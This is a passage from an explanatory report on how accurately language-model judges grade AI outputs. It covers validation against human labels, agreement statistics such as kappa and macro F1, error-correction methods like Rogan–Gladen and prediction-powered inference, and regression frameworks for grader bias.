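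Some of the worst results look more like malfunctions than poor judgement. Four of the five judges had an error of 0.436 or 0.437 on harmful requests after metaprompting, and four of the five had an error of exactly 0.188 on the DNA orders after prompt optimisation. Different models rarely make errors of the same size, so these prompts probably led them to give nearly the same marks. These results are a good reason to test a rewritten prompt before using it, but weak evidence that rewriting always makes judges less accurate.

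The practice examples may also explain why optimisation did badly. GPT-4.1 wrote each answer to deserve a particular score, and the team kept it only if a second model, o4-mini, gave it that score. Tuning a prompt on such examples fits it to language models' scores, which may differ from an expert's. Dev and colleagues think the optimised prompts fitted this artificial data too closely.

They list several other limits. Most of the five judges came from OpenAI, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. All five were old by late 2026. Errors on some benchmarks were so low that mistakes in the experts' scores could hide further improvement. The team recommends the single rubric as a default but advises builders to check any grader against experts in its field before relying on it.

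### Does ProofGrader contradict RAND?

Ma and colleagues got a large improvement from giving the judge more material. They collected 435 proofs that language models had written for 145 competition problems, and experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. Judges then scored the same proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows the average error in points:

| Material given to the judge | o3 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
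| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1.68 | 1.71 | 2.11 | 2.84 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.91 | 2.74 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.14 | 1.30 |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.34 | 1.36 |

Most of the improvement in grading came from the marking scheme. A typical one awards 1, 2, 2 and 2 points for the four main steps of a proof, but caps the total at 5 if the proof of a key lemma is flawed. Adding the reference solution to the scheme helped only o3. Without either, o3 gave poor proofs 1.7 points more than with both, probably because it could not assess how close a proof was to a solution.

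The final grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both materials and takes the median score. This reduced the average error of 0.98 for a single run to 0.93, a small gain for five times as many runs.

These results mostly fit with RAND's. ProofGrader's best prompt is a single rubric, applied in one pass, with information about the particular problem added. RAND's decomposition and metaprompting mainly reorganised or elaborated a general rubric that the judge already had. Ma's team also split the grading into two stages, in which the judge found errors and then assigned a score, and the result resembled RAND's. The error for o3 rose from 0.96 to 1.07, while the error for the weaker o4-mini fell from 1.37 to 1.25. RAND ran each grader only once, at temperature zero, so it did not test whether combining several gradings helps.

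*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) examined how faithfully judges follow the meaning of a rating scale. It found that they were more reliable on criteria they could check against an external reference.

Rubrics written by models have had mixed results. ProofGrader's marking schemes, which a language model wrote, improved grading, but when another model rewrote RAND's rubrics, grading sometimes became much worse. One difference is that ProofGrader's schemes were based on correct solutions to each problem, and experts rated about 85% of them as reasonable and of high quality. Another is that the experts used the same schemes to score the proofs. When Ma's team gave o3 a newly generated scheme, o3 agreed less with the experts, even when the same model had written the new scheme from the same prompt. Some of ProofGrader's accuracy therefore comes from sharing the experts' marking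 scheme, and a builder who writes a new rubric for a new task should expect a smaller gain.

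## Checking a grader against human judgement

A judge model that marks proofs accurately may still misapply a rubric for medical advice, so a builder has to check each new grader on the task it will grade. The standard check compares the grader's verdicts with human labels on the same outputs. The result depends on which outputs the builder samples, who labels them and which statistic summarises the comparison.

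### Collecting the labels

A sound check has five steps:

1. Choose outputs that range from clearly bad to clearly good, with plenty of borderline cases.
2. Have several qualified people label each output independently, using the grader's criteria and without seeing its verdicts.
3. Split the labelled outputs into two parts, keeping all the outputs for any one task in the same part.
4. Adjust the grader's model, prompt and settings on one part only, then run the finished grader on the other.
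5. Report how well the people agreed with one another beside how well the grader agreed with them.

A random sample often contains too few bad outputs to measure the false pass rate. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a pipeline for training medical models, reports an audit in which a clinician checked 60 items of training data and found four unsafe recommendations. A judge model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, flagged two of the four. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unsafe recommendations it would catch runs from about 7% to 93%. A builder can narrow that range by adding more bad outputs to the sample. Overall agreement on that sample won't reflect the normal mix of outputs, so the builder should report error rates for good and bad outputs separately.

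Borderline outputs matter because people find them hardest to judge. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and disagreed about the ones in between. A sample without borderline cases therefore makes both people and graders look more reliable than they are.

Human raters can share the labelling, with each scoring only part of the sample. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. For human rating, they picked 60 of the 3,560 interpretations, balanced by speaker, length of remark and model. Four trained raters scored 45 each, which gave every interpretation three independent ratings.

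Even a large study can skip some of these steps. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 models as judges against 534 human labels, but one person made all the labels, so they can't show how often a second person would have disagreed. The researchers also used about 30 entries from each of their eight datasets to choose the best models and prompts, then scored the winners on the full datasets, including those entries. This probably inflates the winners' scores a little.

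### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a person and a grader mark the same 100 answers:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Person passes** | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| **Person fails** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Their raw agreement is 74 + 14 out of 100, or 88%. But each of them passes 80% of the answers, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Both would pass an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the grader has filled:

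kappa = (0.88 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.20 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 0.63

If a person passes 80 out of 100 answers, a grader that passes everything agrees with that person on 80 of them. Chance agreement is also 80%, so the grader's kappa is 0.

This happens with real data. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, a project to build a medical assistant for midwives in Zanzibar, needed a judge for HealthBench's criteria and compared candidates with physicians' labels. Where the physicians agreed with one another, they had marked 85.2% of the criteria as met. The table counts "met" as a pass, and the last column is a calculation from Ren's other figures:

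| Judge | Raw agreement | False fail rate | False pass rate | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "met" | 85.2% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 3.7% | 55.4% | 0.48 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 16.0% | 32.1% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 29.9% | 18.1% | 0.32 |

A grader that always answers "met" has higher raw agreement with physicians than either gpt-oss-120b or GPT-5. Such a grader gets a kappa of zero, but kappa still ranks Maverick first, although Maverick accepts more than half of the criteria that physicians rejected. Kappa combines false passes and false fails in one number, which doesn't show which error is more common. Ren looked at the two errors separately and chose gpt-oss-120b, partly because its overall share of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians' and partly because it is open-weight. A builder who mainly wants to catch dangerous advice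 might prefer GPT-5, even though it has the lowest agreement and kappa of the three models.

Kappa also depends on the proportion of answers that pass. If the person and the grader each passed half of the answers and still agreed on 88%, kappa would be 0.76 instead of 0.63. Comparing kappas from different datasets can therefore be misleading.

### Rank correlation, mean absolute error and consistency

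Researchers usually report a correlation or an average error for graders that return a number. Rank correlation measures how closely the grader's ordering of the outputs matches the human ordering. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the grader's scores and the human scores.

Rank correlation and mean absolute error can each hide a serious fault. If people give three answers 40, 60 and 80 points, a grader that gives them 60, 80 and 100 has a perfect rank correlation of 1 but scores every answer 20 points too high. A grader that gives all three answers 60 has a mean absolute error of only 13.3 points but does not distinguish good answers from bad ones.

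A third property, consistency, is whether the grader gives the same output the same score each time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured it separately from agreement with people. A small model, GPT-2, wrote three answers to each of 100 questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored each of the 300 answers from 0 to 100. Two open-weight judges, run locally, scored each answer three times with the same rubric.

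| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with the same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Rank correlation with people | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Mean absolute error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score minus people's average | +23.0 | +9.5 |

The more consistent judge was further from the human scores on every measure. Repeating a grading shows how random the grader is, not how accurate, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. Agreement between judges is not much better evidence of accuracy. The two judges' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.53 with each other, but only 0.28 and 0.34 with the human scores.

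The results by category show why one statistic is not enough. Qwen had its smallest average error, 16.4 points, on instruction following, where its scores had a correlation of just 0.15 with people's. On factual questions its error was larger, at 19.5 points, but the correlation was 0.68.

Both judges are small and old, and GPT-2 is far weaker than any system a builder would test today, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current judges. The human scores also agreed unusually closely. The scores of any two of the nine people correlated at 0.97 on average, perhaps because a model this weak gives many plainly wrong answers. Current systems make fewer obvious mistakes, so there will rarely be such a clear standard to check their graders against. But the difference between consistency and accuracy doesn't depend on these details.

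### Why ranking systems is an easier test

Some studies validate a grader by showing that it ranks AI systems in the same order as people do. A grader can pass that test while getting many individual outputs wrong, because errors that affect every system equally don't change the order.

Suppose system A gives good answers 80% of the time and system B 60% of the time. A poor grader gets 30% of its verdicts wrong, whether the answer is good or bad. On average it passes 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62% of A's answers and 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54% of B's. With enough answers it will reliably rank A first, despite its wrong verdicts and scores that are 18 points too low for A and 6 points too low for B.

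*MedPsy* (2026), which introduces a family of small medical models, shows the same pattern. Three open-weight judges scored the models on HealthBench. CompassJudger-2 gave the highest scores and gpt-oss-120b the lowest, but all three ranked the released models in the same order.

Han and colleagues compared their judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with people on both rankings and single outputs. The judge ranked the five models in roughly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.60. This is weak evidence of agreement even on rankings, since a correlation that high is common by chance with only five models. The judge and the people put the same two models at the bottom, which may have been easy because one of them often stopped mid-sentence.

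The judge and the human raters sometimes disagreed widely on single interpretations. When a speaker said "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the speaker was astonished. The raters gave this an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the remark did not explicitly state astonishment. When a speaker made a vague remark about being a maths teacher, a model wrote that the speaker had extensive experience. The raters gave that 2.22 and the judge gave it 5. Part of the gap arose because the judge and the raters used different criteria. Still, a researcher who used the judge's scores to filter out bad interpretations would have lost some of the best ones.

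A ranking test may be enough for someone who only needs to choose between systems. Anyone who filters individual outputs, reads failures one by one or compares a score with a fixed threshold needs a grader that judges single outputs correctly.

### How HealthBench and PaperBench checked their judges

OpenAI compared HealthBench's original judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the comparison set has 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion, and most have verdicts from two physicians.

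OpenAI reported the result as macro F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. The grader that agreed with a person on 88 of 100 answers has an F1 of 0.93 for passes and 0.70 for fails, so its macro F1 is 0.81, compared with 0.44 for the grader that passes everything.

GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709. It agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, and both rates ranged from 55% to 75%. An open-weight judge can do about as well. *MeditronFO* reports a macro F1 of 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B on the same cases, where individual physicians scored 0.672 when compared with their colleagues.

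These two judges look almost interchangeable on this test, yet they produce different scores on the benchmark. For answers from gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4.1 gave 53.0% on the full benchmark and Gemma gave 59.9%. On the hardest 1,000 conversations, GPT-4.1 gave 22.8% and Gemma gave 34.4%. One reason the test doesn't show this difference is that the physicians' labels cover only 34 criteria that recur across conversations. Gemma is stricter than GPT-4.1 on those, but more lenient on the criteria that physicians wrote for particular conversations, which the validation leaves out.

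For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues built a separate test for graders called JudgeEval. They graded every final requirement by hand in partial replications of five papers and treated those verdicts as correct. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost more than twelve times as much, at $830 per paper, so the team used o3-mini.

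The researchers acknowledge that their judge is less accurate than a human expert. The size of the gap is unclear because the results table includes random guessing but not a second human grader. The result also may not fully carry over to real submissions, because the test replications were either new or adapted from the original researchers' code, and an AI agent may make different kinds of mistakes.

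### The Alternative Annotator Test

Agreement statistics have no built-in pass mark. An F1 of 0.83 might be excellent on a task where experts often disagree and poor on one where they almost never do. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the judge model can replace a human labeller. It needs at least three people to label the same outputs, typically 50 to 100 of them.

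1. Set one person aside.
2. For each output, compare how well the judge and the absent person match everyone else's labels. The closer match wins, and a tie counts as a win for both.
3. Calculate the share of outputs that each of them wins. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a fixed allowance.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

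Suppose doctors 1 and 2 pass an answer, doctor 3 fails it and the judge passes it. With doctor 3 set aside, the judge matches both remaining doctors and doctor 3 matches neither, so the judge wins. With doctor 1 set aside, the judge and doctor 1 both match doctor 2 but not doctor 3, so they tie.

The allowance reflects how much cheaper judge models are than people. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained labellers and 0.1 for crowd workers. A judge can therefore pass even if it is worse than an expert. For example, a judge that wins on 75% of outputs, against an expert's 85%, can pass if the sample is large enough.

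The team tried six models, now long out of date, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompt format. No model passed on the tenth, a set of expert judgements from MT-Bench, which was the source of the early evidence in favour of judge models.

The procedure requires the same people to label all the outputs, but many projects spread the work over a large pool. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each output, replaces one with the judge's label and measures how agreement among the three changes. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance but works with more than two labellers. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If alpha is 0.60 among people, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04, to 0.56.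 The judge passes only if the data rule out a larger fall with 95% confidence.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%) with the default prompt, and in 95 (47%) with each judge's best prompt. The 35% figure is the safer guide, because trying up to five prompts on the same outputs gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. About 100 outputs were often enough for the test.

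The dataset mattered more than the choice of judge. Every text judge passed when tested on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on four other datasets. Strong human agreement did not guarantee a pass. On one of the four, a dataset about loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, but swapping in a label from the best judge lowered it to 0.61.

The team could check the test itself on one dataset of small photographs, because the correct labels were known. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Most tasks have no known correct labels, and the test cannot detect mistakes that the judge and the people share.

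### When people disagree with one another

All of these checks treat human labels as the standard, but those labels are often unreliable. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians judged each conversation and agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51. Scores calculated separately from each physician's verdicts differed by an average of 23.5 percentage points per conversation. Nobody could therefore show that a grader's score for one conversation was accurate to within five points by comparing it with either physician alone.

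Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that disagreement in HealthBench came mainly from a few careless or harsh labellers, a problem that better recruitment would solve. Consistent differences between physicians, such as one being stricter than another, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of seven outliers reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

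Poorly specified questions had a clearer effect, with missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubling the odds that physicians would disagree. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Benchmark builders can fix poorly specified questions, but this would not eliminate disagreement, because these flaws explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the disagreement was specific to individual cases, and nothing the researchers measured could predict it.

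A common remedy is to use a panel of experts. Averaging several people's scores cancels some of their individual errors. In the study by Han and colleagues, reliability was between 0.49 and 0.55 for a single rater and between 0.74 and 0.78 for the average of three raters, where 1 is perfect. Panels can also discuss their differences. *JHealthBench-L*, for example, used a further review to settle the verdicts on which its two physicians disagreed.

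The choice of experts still affects the result. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared judges with two groups of physicians, one of 90 members, mostly residents (doctors in specialist training), and one of 45 more senior members. The benchmark's own judge had a macro F1 of 0.844 against the less senior group and 0.808 against the more senior one, and two other judges also matched the less senior group better. How closely the two groups agreed with each other depended on which system they were grading. Agreement was low on about 6% of cases for the three systems with the highest agreement, and on over 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A single overall figure for human agreement would have hidden how much less certain the standard was for some systems than for others.

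Panels help less when people disagree for good reasons. Physicians may differ in how much risk they accept, and people from different backgrounds may differ over whether a remark is offensive. A majority vote gives a 3–2 split the same label as a 5–0 result, which hides the minority's view. A builder who keeps every label can report the grader's agreement separately for unanimous and divided cases, and can check whether its errors fall on one group of people.

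Omar and colleagues ran this test on conversations that people from different demographic groups had labelled for safety. Four judge models passed when the labels were drawn from everyone. When the team repeated the test within each of 13 groups, defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and both versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx labellers. The team also proposes a stricter version for studies of differing views. A judge fails this version if it makes the labels noticeably more uniform than people's own.

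Human labellers can disagree so much that their labels provide no common standard for testing a grader. In simulations by Omar's team, a judge that labelled at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1, because the test permits a larger loss when humans disagree more. The team recommends using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Several of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below that level, including one for synthetic speech where agreement was 0.01. With data like that, a builder needs clearer criteria or better-informed labellers before a comparison with a grader can be very informative.

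## How grading errors change a reported score

A builder who knows a grader's false pass rate and false fail rate can calculate how its errors change a score. If the rates are the same for every model, the grader makes the differences between models look smaller than they are. If the rates vary between models, the grader can show a difference between two equally good models or rank the worse model above the better one.

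### The error formula

The outputs that a grader passes include good outputs that it judged correctly and bad outputs that it accepted by mistake. If the true rate is the share of outputs that are good, then:

reported rate = true rate × (1 − false fail rate) + (1 − true rate) × false pass rate

Suppose a grader has a false pass rate of 10% and a false fail rate of 20%. It grades model A, which gives good answers 40% of the time, and model B, which gives them 60% of the time:

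| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True rate | 40% | 60% |
| Good answers that pass | 40% × 0.8 = 32% | 60% × 0.8 = 48% |
| Bad answers that pass | 60% × 0.1 = 6% | 40% × 0.1 = 4% |
| Reported rate | 38% | 52% |

The reported gap is 14 points instead of the real 20 because Model B has more good answers for the grader to wrongly reject and fewer bad ones for it to wrongly accept. This grader multiplies every gap by 0.7, which is 1 minus its two error rates, 0.1 and 0.2. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that passes good and bad outputs equally often.

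Grading errors can make a score too high or too low, depending on the model's true pass rate. If a grader passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones, the errors cancel out when the true rate is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or one third. Models below that rate score too high, and models above it score too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a false pass rate of 30% and a false fail rate of 10%, which overstates every true rate below 75%.

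Even a tiny error rate can greatly distort the measured rate of something rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a judge model used to find posts that break a platform's rules. If 0.1% of posts break them, and the judge flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the harmless posts, about half of its flags are wrong and the reported rate is 0.19%, almost double the true one.

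### Working back to the true rate

Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

true rate = (reported rate − false pass rate) ÷ (1 − false pass rate − false fail rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It recovers both true rates in the example: (0.38 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 40% for model A, and (0.52 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 60% for model B.

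Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers. The researchers estimated its error rates from the human votes on 10% of the pairs, and used the other 90% to check the corrected win rates of six models. The correction reduced the average bias for all six. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the win rate from human votes in 95% to 99% of trials, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

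### When the errors differ between models

Suppose that models C and D both give good answers 40% of the time. The grader's false fail rate is 20% for both, but its false pass rate is 10% for C and 20% for D, perhaps because D's wrong answers sound more convincing. Model C scores 38% (40% × 0.8 + 60% × 0.1) and model D scores 44% (40% × 0.8 + 60% × 0.2), so D appears six points better when the two are equally good. Grading more answers would not remove this false lead and would make it look more certain. A third model with a true rate of 45% and C's error rates would score 41.5%, below D, even though it is better.

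Correcting both scores with the grader's error rates for C widens D's false lead from 6 points to 8.6. C's corrected score is 40%, while D's is (0.44 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70, or 48.6%. Dividing by 0.70 restores real gaps that the grader's errors had shrunk, but it also enlarges any gap those errors created. Correcting D's score with the grader's error rates for D gives (0.44 − 0.20) ÷ 0.60, or 40%, the same as C's.

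Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case in real data where grading errors reversed a comparison between two models. Two judge models graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. By the key, Gemma scored 4.8 points higher. The judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and correcting them with the same error rates for Gemma and Qwen widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. All four confidence intervals excluded zero, so each result looked like firm evidence that Qwen was better.

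Youden's J, calculated from the judges' error rates, was 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's, so the judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval. A large difference is a warning sign, but a small one does not guarantee that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the data were consistent with equal J for both models, yet the shared correction turned Gemma's true lead of 0.3 points into deficits of 8.9 and 5.7 points.

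A grader can agree well with people overall and still make larger errors on some groups of outputs than on others. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) averaged six judge models' scores on 860 essays by students learning English. The essays covered four topics, and trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics. On a random sample, the judges' average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with people's scores, which researchers often call "substantial agreement". But on a five-point scale, the judges scored one topic 0.15 points higher than people did and another 0.06 points lower. A standard test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), while a corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31).

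In simulations with numerical scores, Arawjo found that such false findings were often most likely when agreement was very high, around 0.8 to 0.9. This is probably because even a small bias becomes statistically detectable when a judge has little random error.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge can agree with people on most outputs and still rank models in the wrong order. If a judge agrees with people on 88% of each model's outputs, its errors could all be false passes for one model and false fails for another. One score would then be 12 points too high and the other 12 points too low, so the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the true scores differ by more than 24 points.

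A weak judge can provably rank stronger models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose the judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and the models it grades are right whenever it is right. The models can then differ in accuracy only on questions the judge gets wrong, where it marks every correct answer as a mistake, so a more accurate model gets a lower score.

Unequal errors can also exaggerate a real difference. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares the raw output of a decompiler (a program that reconstructs source code from compiled software) with versions tidied up by a language model. A judge model and a human rater both preferred the tidied versions, but the judge's gap was 2.8 times the human's. Almost all the disagreement was about the raw output. With one rater and 20 pairs, the study cannot establish whether the judge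 or the rater was wrong.

### Uncertainty in a corrected score

A corrected score is less certain than the raw score appears to be. Suppose the grader from the first example marks 1,000 of model A's answers and gives a score of 38%. The 95% margin of error is 3.0 points, but it is centered on a score biased by grading errors. Even if the builder knew the error rates exactly, the corrected score would be 40% with a margin of 4.3 points, because dividing by 0.7 to correct the score also enlarges the random error.

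In practice, the builder has to estimate the error rates from human labels. With 100 randomly chosen labels, the margin grows to about 10.5 points. Grading a million answers instead of 1,000 would only reduce it to 9.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

The correction becomes unstable as J approaches zero. At a J of 0.1, a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. The formula can also give impossible results. If the false pass rate is 10% and the grader passes only 8% of outputs, the corrected rate is −2.9%. Researchers usually replace a negative rate with zero, but a negative rate may mean the estimated error rates are wrong.

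A defect rate cannot be corrected for missed defects if the grader flags none. This happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, where a judge model flagged no defects in one batch of conversations. If a judge flags defects at a rate of one in ten, the study calculates that the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. This range is rough because the study measured how many types of defect the judge caught, while the correction formula requires the share of individual defects caught.

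The error rates must also come from outputs like those in the evaluation. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the labelled sample contains a different share of good outputs, as long as the grader's error rate on good outputs is the same in both sets, and so is its error rate on bad outputs. That assumption is often hard to check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and corrected the results for 65,704 pairs using labels on 164. None of the labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, so correcting the results for such pairs required assuming that GPT-5.4 had the same error rates on them as on the labelled pairs.

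### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a score without estimating the grader's two error rates. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the evaluator subtracts the average of their labels from the grader's average on the same sample. The evaluator then subtracts this difference from the grader's average on the full set.

Suppose the grader passes 38% of 1,000 answers. People label another 100 answers, chosen at random from the same source, and pass 41 of them. The grader passes 39 of the same 100, so its pass rate on this sample is two percentage points too low. Adding those two points to the original 38% gives a corrected score of 40%, and the evaluator can make this correction without knowing why the grader was too strict.

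A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the grader gets:

corrected rate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the full set − grader's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary PPI and gives 41% + (38% − 39%) = 40%. Setting λ to 0 removes the grader's contribution and leaves the 41% from human grading. PPI++ sets λ to the value that should make the estimate most precise, so a poor grader gets little weight. For this grader, that value is about 0.65, which gives 40.4%.

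Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI gives more precise estimates than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Their variance formulas give these approximate 95% margins for model A, in percentage points, when the grader marks 1,000 outputs:

| Human labels | People's labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | ±17.5 | ±18.1 | ±12.6 |
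| 100 | ±9.6 | ±10.5 | ±7.1 |
| 300 | ±5.5 | ±7.0 | ±4.4 |

With this grader, Rogan–Gladen is slightly less precise than ignoring the grader and averaging the human labels. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, although the correction was almost as precise as human labels alone when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the correction was more precise than human labels alone, even with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

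The Rogan–Gladen correction can require fewer labels than prediction-powered inference (PPI) when an evaluator tests many models, because the evaluator can reuse the same grader error rates if they are stable across models. PPI normally needs new labels for each model. It also needs a random sample, so a builder who adds extra bad outputs to measure the false pass rate cannot use that sample for ordinary PPI.

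PPI avoids the problem of unequal errors when each model has its own labels, but its estimates can still be far off if the judge is very poor. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points with one judge and 13.7 with another, when the true lead was 4.8. For one of these judges, the 95% interval ran from 5.9 to 23.7 points and missed the true value.

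PPI saves more human labels when the grader's verdicts correlate more closely with people's. Arawjo suggests aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4, at which each human label is as informative as about 1.5 labels used without the grader, and abandoning a grader that falls below 0.2. Arawjo also recommends collecting at least 30 random labels for each model or condition, separate from any used to adjust the grader.

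A judge model saves the fewest human labels when it grades the newest models. Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no more accurate at a task than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, savings were larger only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference (PPI) to ranking models from human preferences when earlier votes determine which pair of models people compare next.

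### The AI Security Institute's regression framework

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has proposed estimating the grader's errors and the models' performance together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, do this with a Bayesian regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect. In simplified form, the regression is:

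score = overall average + grader effect + model effect + grader–model interaction

The grader effect measures how strict or lenient a grader is overall, and the model effect measures how much better one model is than another. The interaction measures whether a grader is stricter or more lenient with one model than with the rest.

Suppose a person gives model A an average of 7 out of 10 and model B an average of 6. A judge that gives them 5 and 4 is two points stricter but finds the same one-point gap. A judge that gives them 7 and 4 finds a three-point gap, and the regression attributes the extra two points to the interaction. Without human scores for both models, nobody could tell whether that judge was biased or model A really was three points better.

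The real regression works on a hidden continuous scale, which it divides into the ten possible marks. The step from 5 to 6 can therefore represent a bigger improvement than the step from 9 to 10. The estimated effects are on the hidden scale, so an evaluator has to convert them into marks before deciding whether they are large enough to matter.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data. In one example, a person and two judge models from different companies score answers from both companies' models. According to the regression, model A is better overall and each judge seems to favour its own company's model. The plausible ranges for that favouritism partly overlap, so the researchers say they would need more data to confirm the favouritism.

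The same approach can explain why graders disagree. In another simulation, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which would normally suggest the scores were useless. When the researchers removed each grader's average strictness, agreement rose substantially. The graders had mostly agreed about which answers were better but differed in how generously they marked. An evaluator could correct for that difference, whereas random disagreement would call for a clearer rubric or a better judge.

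The framework can also include answer length, the difficulty of each question and differences among human graders. The institute has released it as an open-source package called HiBayes. The simulations show that the regression can detect effects the researchers built into the data, but real graders may have biases that nobody thought to include.

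## Biases of judge models

A judge model is biased if something other than quality consistently pushes its verdicts in one direction. A bias that helps one system more than another can change their ranking. Researchers can detect some biases without human labels by changing a feature that should not matter, such as the order of two answers. Detecting others, such as strictness, requires comparing the verdicts with a trusted standard.

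### Position

The usual test for position bias is to show the judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks the first answer both times, it has chosen a different winner each time, so at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

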